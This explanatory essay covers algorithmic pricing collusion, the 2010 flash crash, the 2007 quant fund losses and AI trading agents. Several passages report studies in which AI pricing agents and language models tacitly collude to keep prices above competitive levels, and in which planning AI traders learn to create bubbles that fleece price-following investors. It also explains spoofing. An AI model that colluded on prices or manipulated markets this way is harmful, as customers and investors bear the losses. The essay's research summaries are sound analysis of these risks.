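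Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, give good reasons to doubt that firms should ignore their rivals on purpose, even though doing so can raise profits. Their sellers fit a straight demand line and add small random changes to their prices. When these experiments fade, sellers that ignore each other can end up at many different prices, some of them near the collusive level. In the simulations, the near-collusive outcomes disappeared once one seller experimented much more than the other. The more active seller learns the best reply to its rival's price, and the less active one generally doesn't, so each has a reason to keep experimenting. If both experiment permanently, prices approach the competitive level. The proof requires the experiments to be large compared with the rivals' influence on demand, but the simulations converged without this. A seller that includes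 rivals' prices in its model reaches the competitive level without permanent experiments, and so earns more than sellers that leave them out. Wu and Zeevi therefore describe the high prices as "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

### Programs that punish price cuts

A program that observes its rival's price can learn something closer to collusion in the ordinary sense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for each price the seller might charge after each combination of recent prices. After every period, the program moves one entry towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best option in the new situation. The table can therefore reflect that a price cut today leads to a less profitable market tomorrow, which a UCB seller cannot represent.

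Calvano and colleagues found that these programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The threat of this punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Two UCB sellers charging $0.75 have no such threat to deter them, and either could gain by undercutting the other.

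High prices alone don't reveal which of these mechanisms is at work. For example, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Learned punishment would fit this pattern, and so would correlated experiments. (AI speculators in securities markets raise the same difficulty.)

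An experimenter can force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds, but the response can be misleading. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes a trained Q-learner that also cut its price below its earlier level when the experimenters forced its rival to charge more. Punishing a rival for raising its price would not help keep prices high. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, therefore compared how trained and untrained programs reacted.

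The experiments also varied when sellers could change their prices. Most simulations let both sellers change prices at the same moment, which real shops rarely do. Q-learners with no memory of past prices can also end up at high prices together, but this stopped when the sellers changed their prices at independent times. Sellers that could see the rival's current price kept colluding even then. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change colluded only when updates were mostly simultaneous. Random timing could therefore be an easy remedy for some kinds of high prices but do little against others.

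### When the rival is unfamiliar

Two pricing programs that train together learn about each other as well as the market, just as the laser-tag agents of Lanctot and colleagues learned about their training partners. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which trained algorithms stopped colluding and priced competitively when they faced opponents from outside their training.

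The UCB result is similarly fragile. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, matched seven standard learning algorithms against each other in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Two UCB sellers kept prices near the highest permitted level, but when one faced a different algorithm, prices fell to the competitive level in five of six cases.

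Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar swap with language models in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, told to maximise long-run profit, settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The researchers then replaced one copy with a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. Prices averaged only 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learner's table stayed fixed and 8 percent when it kept learning, and no run settled within 1,000 periods. The language model held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation, while the Q-learner jumped between prices. This failure to coordinate meant lower prices for customers.

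Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's signals. But poor training may be enough to explain it, because the Q-learner's table entries for price pairs that two Q-learners seldom visit are based on little experience. Differences between the agents also do not by themselves prevent high prices. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one copy of the language model with a smaller 14-billion-parameter model, prices still settled 21 percent above the competitive level, though they took more than twice as long to do so.

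Lee's experiment varied the mix more widely, with four sellers run by inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Four copies of Google's Gemini captured an average of 72 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and 19 of 20 runs settled. Replacing two of them with Anthropic's Claude raised the share to 92 percent. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took those places instead, one run in 20 settled. Across all the mixes, 11 of 100 runs that included the OpenAI model settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. The effects of particular mixes on profit are less certain, because most could be due to chance after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

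Gemini was exploitable when it shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers. It charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, and this small gap gave DeepSeek 87 percent of the extra monopoly profit per seller and Gemini 59 percent. Across all markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

Even sellers with familiar rivals could get stuck at a bad price. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs no seller ever changed its price. The sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, yet their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 13 times as much in that period. No seller tried the cut, so, as with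 the two UCB sellers in lockstep, they never got the data that would have exposed the mistake.

Language models can also exploit pricing programs that learn more slowly. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, a language model that revised its pricing every 25 periods took 71 to 72 percent of total profit over 2,000 periods against each of four standard learners, including UCB. It mostly did this by undercutting them while they were still experimenting with high prices. Such learners can need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, so a guarantee about where they end up does little to protect them against a rival that adapts within a few hundred.

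The advantage reversed against a learner that used the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned. When its rival was a language model that chose a new price each period, the learner stayed one or two price steps below it and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The language model kept its price high for about 200 periods before abandoning that price.

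## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike Amazon, where a pricing program can see which shops it competes with, a futures exchange keeps traders' identities secret. A program there trades with thousands of accounts but sees only prices, volumes and waiting orders. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes, already down for the day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. No economic news explained either move.

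The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and each E-mini was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains if the index falls. An electronic order book lists the prices at which traders are waiting to buy or sell and the quantity at each price. Market makers keep both buy and sell orders in the book and earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices. High-frequency traders also buy and sell all day without building up large holdings, but their programs trade far more often and react within thousandths of a second.

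### The sale, the fall and the halt

Share prices had been falling since the morning because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time, waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. These figures come from a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch published an edited version of the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

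At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order finished.

| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent in four minutes |
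| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| about 2:51 | The program sells its last contracts |
| about 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

Stop orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level, sped up the end of the fall. The chairman of the exchange's parent company described the sequence to Congress five days later, in Duffy (2010), *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. One second before the halt, the E-mini stood just under 1,070 index points. Several sellers pushed it down to 1,062, where a stop order for 150 contracts took it to 1,058.25. That set off another stop order for 150 contracts, and the price reached 1,056.

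The exchange had a safeguard called stop logic, which pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. It triggered a five-second pause, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but the exchange matched none of them. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

### Volume without new buyers

The fund company had sold this many contracts in a day once before, in the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On May 6 the sale took about 20 minutes.

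Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders then double the volume to 20,000 by passing contracts back and forth, the program's next sale doubles to 1,800, even though no new buyers have entered the market.

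Some of the contracts that change hands will be ones the program itself has just sold. Let B be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute anyway, and m the number of times each contract from the program changes hands before somebody keeps it, counting the first sale. If volume in one minute is V, then

volume in the next minute = B + m × 0.09 × V,

and volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09m). With B at 10,000 and m at 1, volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at about 21,700 and the program sells almost 2,000 a minute. At twelve times or more, volume and sales keep growing until the order is complete.

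Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 that afternoon, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so this trading came too late to add much to them before the low. The feedback must have come mainly from trading between 2:41 and 2:44, when high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts and reduced their holdings by about 2,000.

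The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the order was too small to blame for the crash. The order made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, and its figures are compatible with the feedback. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, sales equal to 9 percent of the first minute's volume make up only 4.5 percent of the second's.

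Share of volume is also a poor measure of pressure on the price when so much of the volume comes from traders passing contracts on. The staff report counted "fundamental" traders, who were building up or reducing a position rather than trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. If it had stayed out and nobody else had acted differently, fundamental buyers would have bought roughly all the contracts that the remaining fundamental sellers sold.

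CME Group's stronger objection is that more than half of the order went through while the price was rising. The staff report's figures imply that the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall and around 7,000 a minute during the recovery. The volume rule did speed up the selling, but the faster selling did not push the price down once buyers had returned.

### What the account records show

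Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined how the short-term traders behaved. They sorted over 15,000 accounts using a record of every E-mini trade during regular hours from May 3 to May 6, which identified the account on each side. They classified an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days and kept its holdings small relative to its trading. For example, its closing position could average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume.

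The 16 most active intermediaries formed the high-frequency group, and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, the market-maker group. The groups were based only on data from the three days before the crash, so an account that began building up large holdings on May 6 stayed in its group, and its change of behaviour would appear in the results.

The high-frequency group handled about 34 percent of the volume before the crash and 29 percent on the day. Yet the two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, compared with an order for 75,000.

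Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's purchases and sales with price changes, second by second. On the first three days, market makers bought as the price fell and sold as it rose. High-frequency traders did the opposite over intervals of a few seconds. During the fall on May 6, the relationship between price changes and holdings stayed statistically the same for high-frequency traders but changed for market makers. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, while market makers kept what they had bought until after it.

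Part of the high-frequency traders' skill lay in buying the last contracts at the old price just before it rose. Before the crash, they normally made 34 percent of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but they made 58 percent of the last 100 such purchases before a price increase. Immediately after the increase, their share was 15 percent.

Such a strategy needs a forecast for the next few seconds but no explanation of why a fund is selling. The unusual seller may therefore have caused no problem for these traders' models, and the traders' small holdings limited the losses from any mistake. However, a program that failed to notice the unusual conditions would also have carried on as before, so unchanged behaviour does not prove that a model was good. The data also covered only completed trades, not offers that traders withdrew from the order book.

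### Firms that stopped trading

As the E-mini began to recover, a second crisis developed in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could check what was happening before trading again. The E-mini's fall set off many of these pauses at about the same time.

The firms' staff then had a few minutes to decide whether the extreme prices were errors in the data, whether their holdings were already too large, and whether their computers could handle the traffic. Some also feared that a "cataclysmic event" had happened that they did not yet know about and that, according to the staff report, their "strategies were not designed to handle". Some firms then offered to trade smaller amounts or widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Others went back to manual trading in a few securities, and a significant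 number withdrew completely.

The exchanges' power to cancel trades gave firms another reason for caution. Suppose a firm buys a share for $15 that was worth $40 a few minutes earlier, and hedges by selling a related security. If the exchange later cancels the purchase as an obvious error, the firm is left with only the sale, and loses money if prices recover. Exchanges cancelled trades that day if the price was at least 60 percent away from the share's 2:40 p.m. price, but firms could not know the cut-off in advance.

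With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price reached "stub quotes", which were offers at absurd prices, such as a cent, that market makers left in the book to meet their duty to quote at all times. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Buy orders could also reach stub quotes, and some shares traded at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made in the 20 minutes after 2:40, because their prices were so extreme. Over 98 percent of all shares still traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

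This was freezing, but pausing was a sensible choice for each firm. The designers had preset the limits because they knew their strategies might not work in every market. One firm's pause would have done little harm, but when many firms paused together, the market lost buyers, which made prices look even less believable.

Staff also had some reason to distrust the data. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the public feed with growing delays from about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labelling the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. They could not tell whether the delay had driven traders away or resulted from the rush of trading. The staff report concludes that delays were not the main cause of the crash.

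### A wrong model or too little capacity?

No outside analyst has the specifications of the programs that traded that day, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, so any claim about their model classes has to rest on behaviour. The evidence is strongest for the sell program because its rule is public. The program had no way to distinguish a buyer who would keep a contract from a trader who would resell it in a second, and it did not use the falling price as a warning. It treated trading volume as outside information even though its own sales helped to raise that volume, much as bordeebook's rule for pricing a book about flies treated a rival's price.

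The program may not have had a wrong belief. It carried out its instructions correctly, and the fund company could have chosen a program that also took price and time into account, as it had done before. A badly chosen instruction therefore explains the program's behaviour about as well as a misspecified model does.

The main rival explanation for the intermediaries' behavior is that they had limited capacity to bear risk. A market maker who buys during a fall may have to hold the contracts while they lose value, and its capital limits how many it can hold. Even a market maker with a perfect model of the seller would stop buying at that limit or demand a much lower price. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues studied fit this explanation well. Fundamental sellers outsold fundamental buyers by about 30,000 contracts, five times the largest combined position the intermediaries held on any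 of the four days.

But an order of this size should not normally have moved the price so far. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how large orders move prices, using about 400,000 orders from investors who were moving whole portfolios. They adjusted the result for the much faster pace of trading in index futures. Their formula predicts a fall of 0.61 percent for the fund company's order, and the conventional method predicts 0.03 percent. The actual fall was 5.12 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed of the sale, which their formula leaves out, and the fragile state of the market that afternoon made the fall worse.

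Another part of the gap may come from traders who link the futures and share markets. When E-minis become cheap, these arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY or the underlying shares, so a seller of futures indirectly reaches buyers in the share market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present suggestive evidence that this link broke down and left the fund company dependent on futures buyers alone. They estimate that this happened about a minute before the halt.

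For roughly three minutes after the halt, SPY traded at a premium to the E-mini that reached five index points or more. Traders could in principle have bought the E-mini, sold SPY and kept the difference. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs saw the opportunity but had already reached their risk limits. However, firms that distrusted the prices would also have stayed out, and the price records are consistent with both explanations.

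Intermediaries' limited capacity to take on positions explains the fall in the E-mini itself better than the limits of their models do, since their holdings stayed within the usual range and high-frequency traders did not change how they traded. Firms' withdrawal from trading individual shares owed more to the limits of their models. They told investigators they feared events their strategies did not cover, although they also cited their risk limits. A firm could face both problems within minutes, as losses used up its capital and strange prices reduced its confidence in its model.

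### Orders that nobody meant to fill

Five years after the crash, US authorities alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, had contributed to it. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. If a large quantity appears for sale just above the current price, a program that treats every waiting order as genuine may predict a fall and sell. The spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the false orders.

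According to the complaint, Sarao had software that kept four to six very large sell orders in the book at once. It moved them as the price moved, always keeping them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them. On May 6 the software ran for over two hours before the steep fall, with close to $200 million of orders. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) said the aim was to create a false appearance of supply that would make others react.

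Spoofing is a clear case of exploitation because the spoofer profits from a predictable response to orders that look like any others. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a settlement that the CFTC (2016) submitted to the court, he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6. He had already spent four months in a London jail when a judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

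The CFTC alleged only that Sarao's orders contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which in turn contributed to the conditions for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. They compared the imbalance, measured as contracts offered for sale minus contracts bid for, with the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts on offer at the price levels Sarao typically used was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash.

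Even if an effect of that size had recurred every five seconds for two hours, the total would have been only about 20 basis points. The link between such orders and the price was also no longer statistically significant when Aldrich and colleagues excluded May 6 from the sample. According to the CFTC's own complaint, Sarao used the software on over 400 days, nearly all of which passed without a crash.

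Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. But their estimate averages over mostly calmer days, so it could understate the orders' effect on a market already short of buyers. They also concede that some programs may have looked for imbalances like those his orders created, and that slower traders may have left the market as a result. If so, no later analysis could rule out this indirect effect. Sarao's spoofing probably made the fall slightly worse, but the crash can be explained without it.

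### Trading halts since the crash

Circuit breakers are rules that stop trading after a price has moved by a set amount. The United States had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they did not operate on May 6. Duffy explained that the Dow Jones index was down by just under 10 percent at its lowest, and at that hour only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading. The five-second pause applied only to futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rule, but orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, which Duffy blamed for worsening some of the falls.

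CME Group and the staff report both credit the pause with the E-mini's recovery. The timing fits, and buy orders could build up while nobody was able to sell. Aldrich and colleagues are more cautious, because the normal link between futures and SPY did not return until about 2:55 and the labelling of late trade reports is another possible explanation. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single episode.

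Regulators extended trading pauses to individual shares after the crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, and in September it added many more companies and some funds. It also banned stub quotes later that year. In 2013 a rule called limit up–limit down began to replace the pauses. It blocks trades outside a moving band around the recent price, and stops trading for a few minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. Under revised market-wide circuit breakers, for most of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes.

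These rules work without identifying what kind of trader is behind a fall. A price band would have prevented the sale of an Accenture share for a cent whether the cause was a badly designed program, a spoofer or faulty data. But because the rules don't distinguish between causes, they also stop trading when prices are falling for good reasons.

As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes on each of four days, March 9, 12, 16 and 18. On the first three, the S&P 500 still closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on March 16 it ended 12 percent down. Investors were reacting to real bad news, which a pause could not change. In the 2010 crash, most buyers had withdrawn for only a few minutes, and a pause could give them time to return.

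Trading halts triggered by a large move in a share price or an index offer little protection when losses build up over days while the overall market barely moves, as happened to a group of similar funds in August 2007.

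## Funds and AI traders that run the same strategy

On August 7 and 8, 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost money at a rate that was practically impossible according to their risk models. The S&P 500 rose on both days. Nearly all the losers were quantitative funds, or "quants", which choose shares by computer model. They had built their portfolios so that moves in the overall market would hardly affect them. Within days, the press was reporting losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month.

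The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical size of a swing. If daily returns followed a bell curve, even a fall of seven standard deviations would happen only about once in 3 billion years of trading. Several days of 25-standard deviation moves are therefore strong evidence that the model was wrong.

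### Buying losers and selling winners

These funds held long/short portfolios, meaning that they owned some shares ("long" positions) and had borrowed and sold others, hoping to buy them back more cheaply ("short" positions). When the market as a whole falls, a fund with equal amounts of each loses money on its long positions and makes about as much on its short ones.

A contrarian strategy is a simple way to choose the shares: buy what has just fallen and short what has just risen. The funds' actual holdings were secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a contrarian strategy to see what might have happened to them. For N shares, their rule sets each day's holdings as

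weight of share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return).

Suppose three shares returned −3, 0 and +3 percent yesterday. The rule buys the first, say $100 of it, shorts the same amount of the third and ignores the second. If the first share now rises by 1 percent and the third falls by 1 percent, the strategy earns $2. US rules required an ordinary investor to have $100 in capital for these positions, so the return would be 2 percent. A securities firm could sometimes hold the same positions with $25 and would then earn 8 percent. Its leverage, the ratio of its positions to its capital, would be 8 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for the ordinary investor.

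Khandani and Lo applied the rule to thousands of US shares from 1995 to August 2007. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, as more money went into similar strategies. A fund needed about 9 to 1 leverage in 2007 to match what 2 to 1 leverage had earned in 1998. The table gives the simulated returns for the week of the losses, and one column multiplies them by four to show the effect of 8 to 1 leverage.

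| August 2007 | Contrarian strategy at 2 to 1 | The same at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.0% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% | +0.04% |

The strategy's loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations and its gain on Friday was 11.4, based on how much its returns varied in 2006. Over the week, it lost only 0.43 percent at 2-to-1 leverage.

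### One forced seller and many similar portfolios

Khandani and Lo suggest that the trouble began when a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly sold a similar portfolio, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. To close a long/short portfolio, the owner sells the long positions and buys back the short ones. This trading pushed down the prices of shares that other quants owned and pushed up the prices of shares they had shorted, so they lost money on both. The market index hardly moved because the sales and purchases roughly balanced.

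In the three-share example, suppose the first share fell and the third rose because of a forced seller. The contrarian takes the other side of the seller's trades. If the seller has more to sell the next day, the first share may fall and the third may rise by another 1 percent each. The contrarian then loses $2, but its rule still recommends the same trade because it favors buying after any fall, whether or not the seller has finished.

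Leverage then spread the losses from fund to fund. A fund with $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions that loses $2 million must close about $16 million of positions to return to 8 to 1 leverage. Closing them moves prices further against every fund with similar holdings, which forces some of those funds to close positions too.

Funds that cut their positions also missed much of Friday's recovery. With the simulated returns and 8 to 1 leverage, a fund that kept its positions steady lost about 4 percent from Tuesday to Friday. One that halved them on Thursday evening lost about 16 percent, and one that closed them all lost 27 percent. But a fund whose lenders were demanding cash may not have been able to keep its positions.

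The recovery is good evidence that the strategies had not simply stopped working. Khandani and Lo also tested the contrarian strategy on August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing after bad bets on bonds, and found no discernible effect. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and long/short share portfolios, these portfolios held less money, and the funds used less leverage.

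### What the trade records add

Daily prices could not show when the selling started. In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 companies between July and September 2007. They simulated portfolios built on five common measures of a share's appeal, such as its price relative to book value. They also simulated a market maker that bought shares that had just fallen and sold shares that had just risen.

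Portfolios of cheap-looking shares lost value steadily through July, which suggests that somebody was already selling them. The trade records point to two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1 and from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on August 6. The second burst is not visible in the daily simulation, which shows a gain for August 6.

The simulated market maker lost money in the week of August 6 but made money before and after. That week, it did better the longer it held each position. Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers started risking less capital on August 8. With fewer buyers waiting, each forced sale would have moved prices further, much as in the flash crash three years later.

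This explanation remains a conjecture. Khandani and Lo could not identify the first seller or its motive, and they had no account records like the ones researchers later used to study the flash crash. Their evidence is that simulated portfolios lost money when real funds did. In their first paper, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by the second, they thought that even those directly involved might not have understood the wider situation.

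### A population of similar funds

After the losses, the bank analyst Matthew Rothman wrote that risk models had left out the possibility of quants "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion", which Khandani and Lo quote as part of an early diagnosis of the week. A risk model based on past returns can include the risk from shares that usually fall together, but it will miss the risk that a fund's holdings fall together because other funds own them too, unless the past data include a similar rush to sell.

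The counterparts in this case were funds running the same strategy, so a fund could have predicted much of their behaviour by asking what it would do itself after losing 11 percent in a day. It would also have needed to know how many such funds there were and how much they had borrowed, and that information was private.

Even a fund that understood all this might have had to sell once its lenders demanded cash. A better model would have helped earlier, when the fund chose how much to borrow. Funds with the wrong model underestimated the risk and so left themselves too little capital to survive it comfortably.

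### AI agents that manage clients' savings

If millions of people let AI agents built on the same few models manage their investments, a new crowd could form. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates how such agents might affect share prices, and reports that one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

Kohli's market contains 20 large US companies, with returns resampled from 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent forms an opinion of every share. Part of the opinion is common to all AI models, part is specific to the provider, and part is personal to the client. The agents also tend to expect recent returns to continue. They update their plans when clients talk to them, and clients do this more often after large market moves.

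In a separate daily risk check, half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30 percent cut theirs by half when a client's account has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak. The agents' trades then move prices.

With many clients, the number of effectively independent opinions approaches

1 / ( (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H) ).

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that is personal to clients, c is the share of the rest that is common to all models, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. Kohli's values of h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66 give about 2.0, so millions of clients would think like about two independent investors. Even if every client used a different provider, the figure would be only 3.5.

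In the simulations, these shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another and did not cause market-wide selling. Kohli found that the five-day fall in the share index caused by the agents exceeded 1.41 percent only 1 percent of the time when they managed 5 percent of the market, and 2.16 percent equally rarely when they managed 15 percent. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference. The risk checks, by contrast, made many agents cut their holdings of every share at the same time.

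The remedies that worked therefore changed the automatic rules:

- Spreading trades over five days reduced the measure of market-wide selling by 24 percent.
- Giving agents different thresholds and risk settings reduced it by 52 percent.
- Capping the agents' total trading when it became unusually heavy reduced it by 27 to 59 percent, depending on the cap.
- Combining the three reduced it by 63 percent, at no measurable cost to clients.

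Varied settings worked best against selling triggered by volatility, and slower trading worked best against selling triggered by a client's losses.

When agents acted on their opinions more strongly, the largest moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.90 to 4.85 percent, while market-wide selling hardly changed. To reduce crowding, Kohli recommends a variety of models and more personal advice, and the results support personal advice more strongly. Making opinions more personal reduced the shares' moves relative to the index by 10 to 15 percent. Spreading clients over more providers reduced them by about 5 percent when agents acted strongly on their opinions, and had no measurable effect otherwise. The combined changes to the automatic rules reduced them by 24 percent.

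Spreading clients across providers did help when one provider failed. Kohli gave false bad news to the agents of a single provider. The market fell by as much as 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers.

Unlike the funds in the account of August 2007, the simulated agents reacted mostly to the same outside events and only slightly to one another's sales. Kohli's index for forecasting the worst selling worked equally well without its feedback term. The agents also sometimes softened a crash. In a replay of 2008, agents with 10 percent of the market made the lowest point 1.5 percentage points shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. In a replay of the much faster crash of 2020, they made it 8.6 points deeper.

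These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and Kohli notes that large-scale data on the trades of real AI agents do not yet exist. The market also has no traders who look for shares that others are dumping. Such traders could dampen the falls by buying, or deepen them by selling first.

### Speculators that profit from price followers

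AI traders can also profit from behaving alike, at the expense of investors with simpler models. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. In the first, several Q-learning programs, similar to those in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments, receive early information about an asset's value. If they compete, each trades heavily on the information, which moves the price and reduces the others' profits. In many of the simulations, the programs learned to trade less and earned more.

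Why the programs avoided heavy trading depended on how much random trading there was. In a quiet market, they learned that trading heavily would push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade heavily too. In a very noisy market, a few bad results led them to avoid it, and because they all made the same mistake, they all benefited. Goldstein calls the second case "artificial stupidity". At noise levels in between, the programs competed. As with pricing programs, an outsider who sees only the high profits can't tell whether they come from a learned threat or a shared mistake.

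In the second set of simulations, the programs could plan ahead. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market that also contains arbitrageurs with limited means to correct wrong prices, and investors who buy when prices rise. The programs learned to exploit those investors.

Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from $100 to $102. The programs together buy 1,000 units at an average of $103, which is already more than the asset is worth. Followers see the rise and start buying, which pushes the price higher. The programs sell them the 1,000 units at an average of $106, and the price falls back to $102. The programs have made $3,000 and the followers have lost $4,000. The other $1,000 went to the people who sold to the programs at an average of $103. The programs can also run the scheme in reverse, by pushing a price down.

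The followers' model can work well in other markets, such as those where news spreads slowly and a rising price predicts a further rise. But it cannot represent a rise that somebody created to attract the followers. Creating such a rise resembles spoofing, except that the planning programs actually buy the asset.

Coordination is difficult because each program has an incentive to sell before the others once the price is high. If one program abandons the plan early, no large bubble forms, and the others have little means of punishing it. According to Dou, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using rules that depended on past prices. They settled on creating bubbles when price chasing was strong.

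Goldstein argues such results are likely to carry over to real markets because the programs don't know whether they are in an experiment. This removes one common worry about laboratory studies, but the simulated market may still be unrealistic. Real investors who kept losing money by chasing prices might stop or run out of money. The speculators also learned alongside one another, and Keppo and colleagues found that pricing programs often stopped coordinating when given an unfamiliar partner. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) says early theoretical work suggests humans may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

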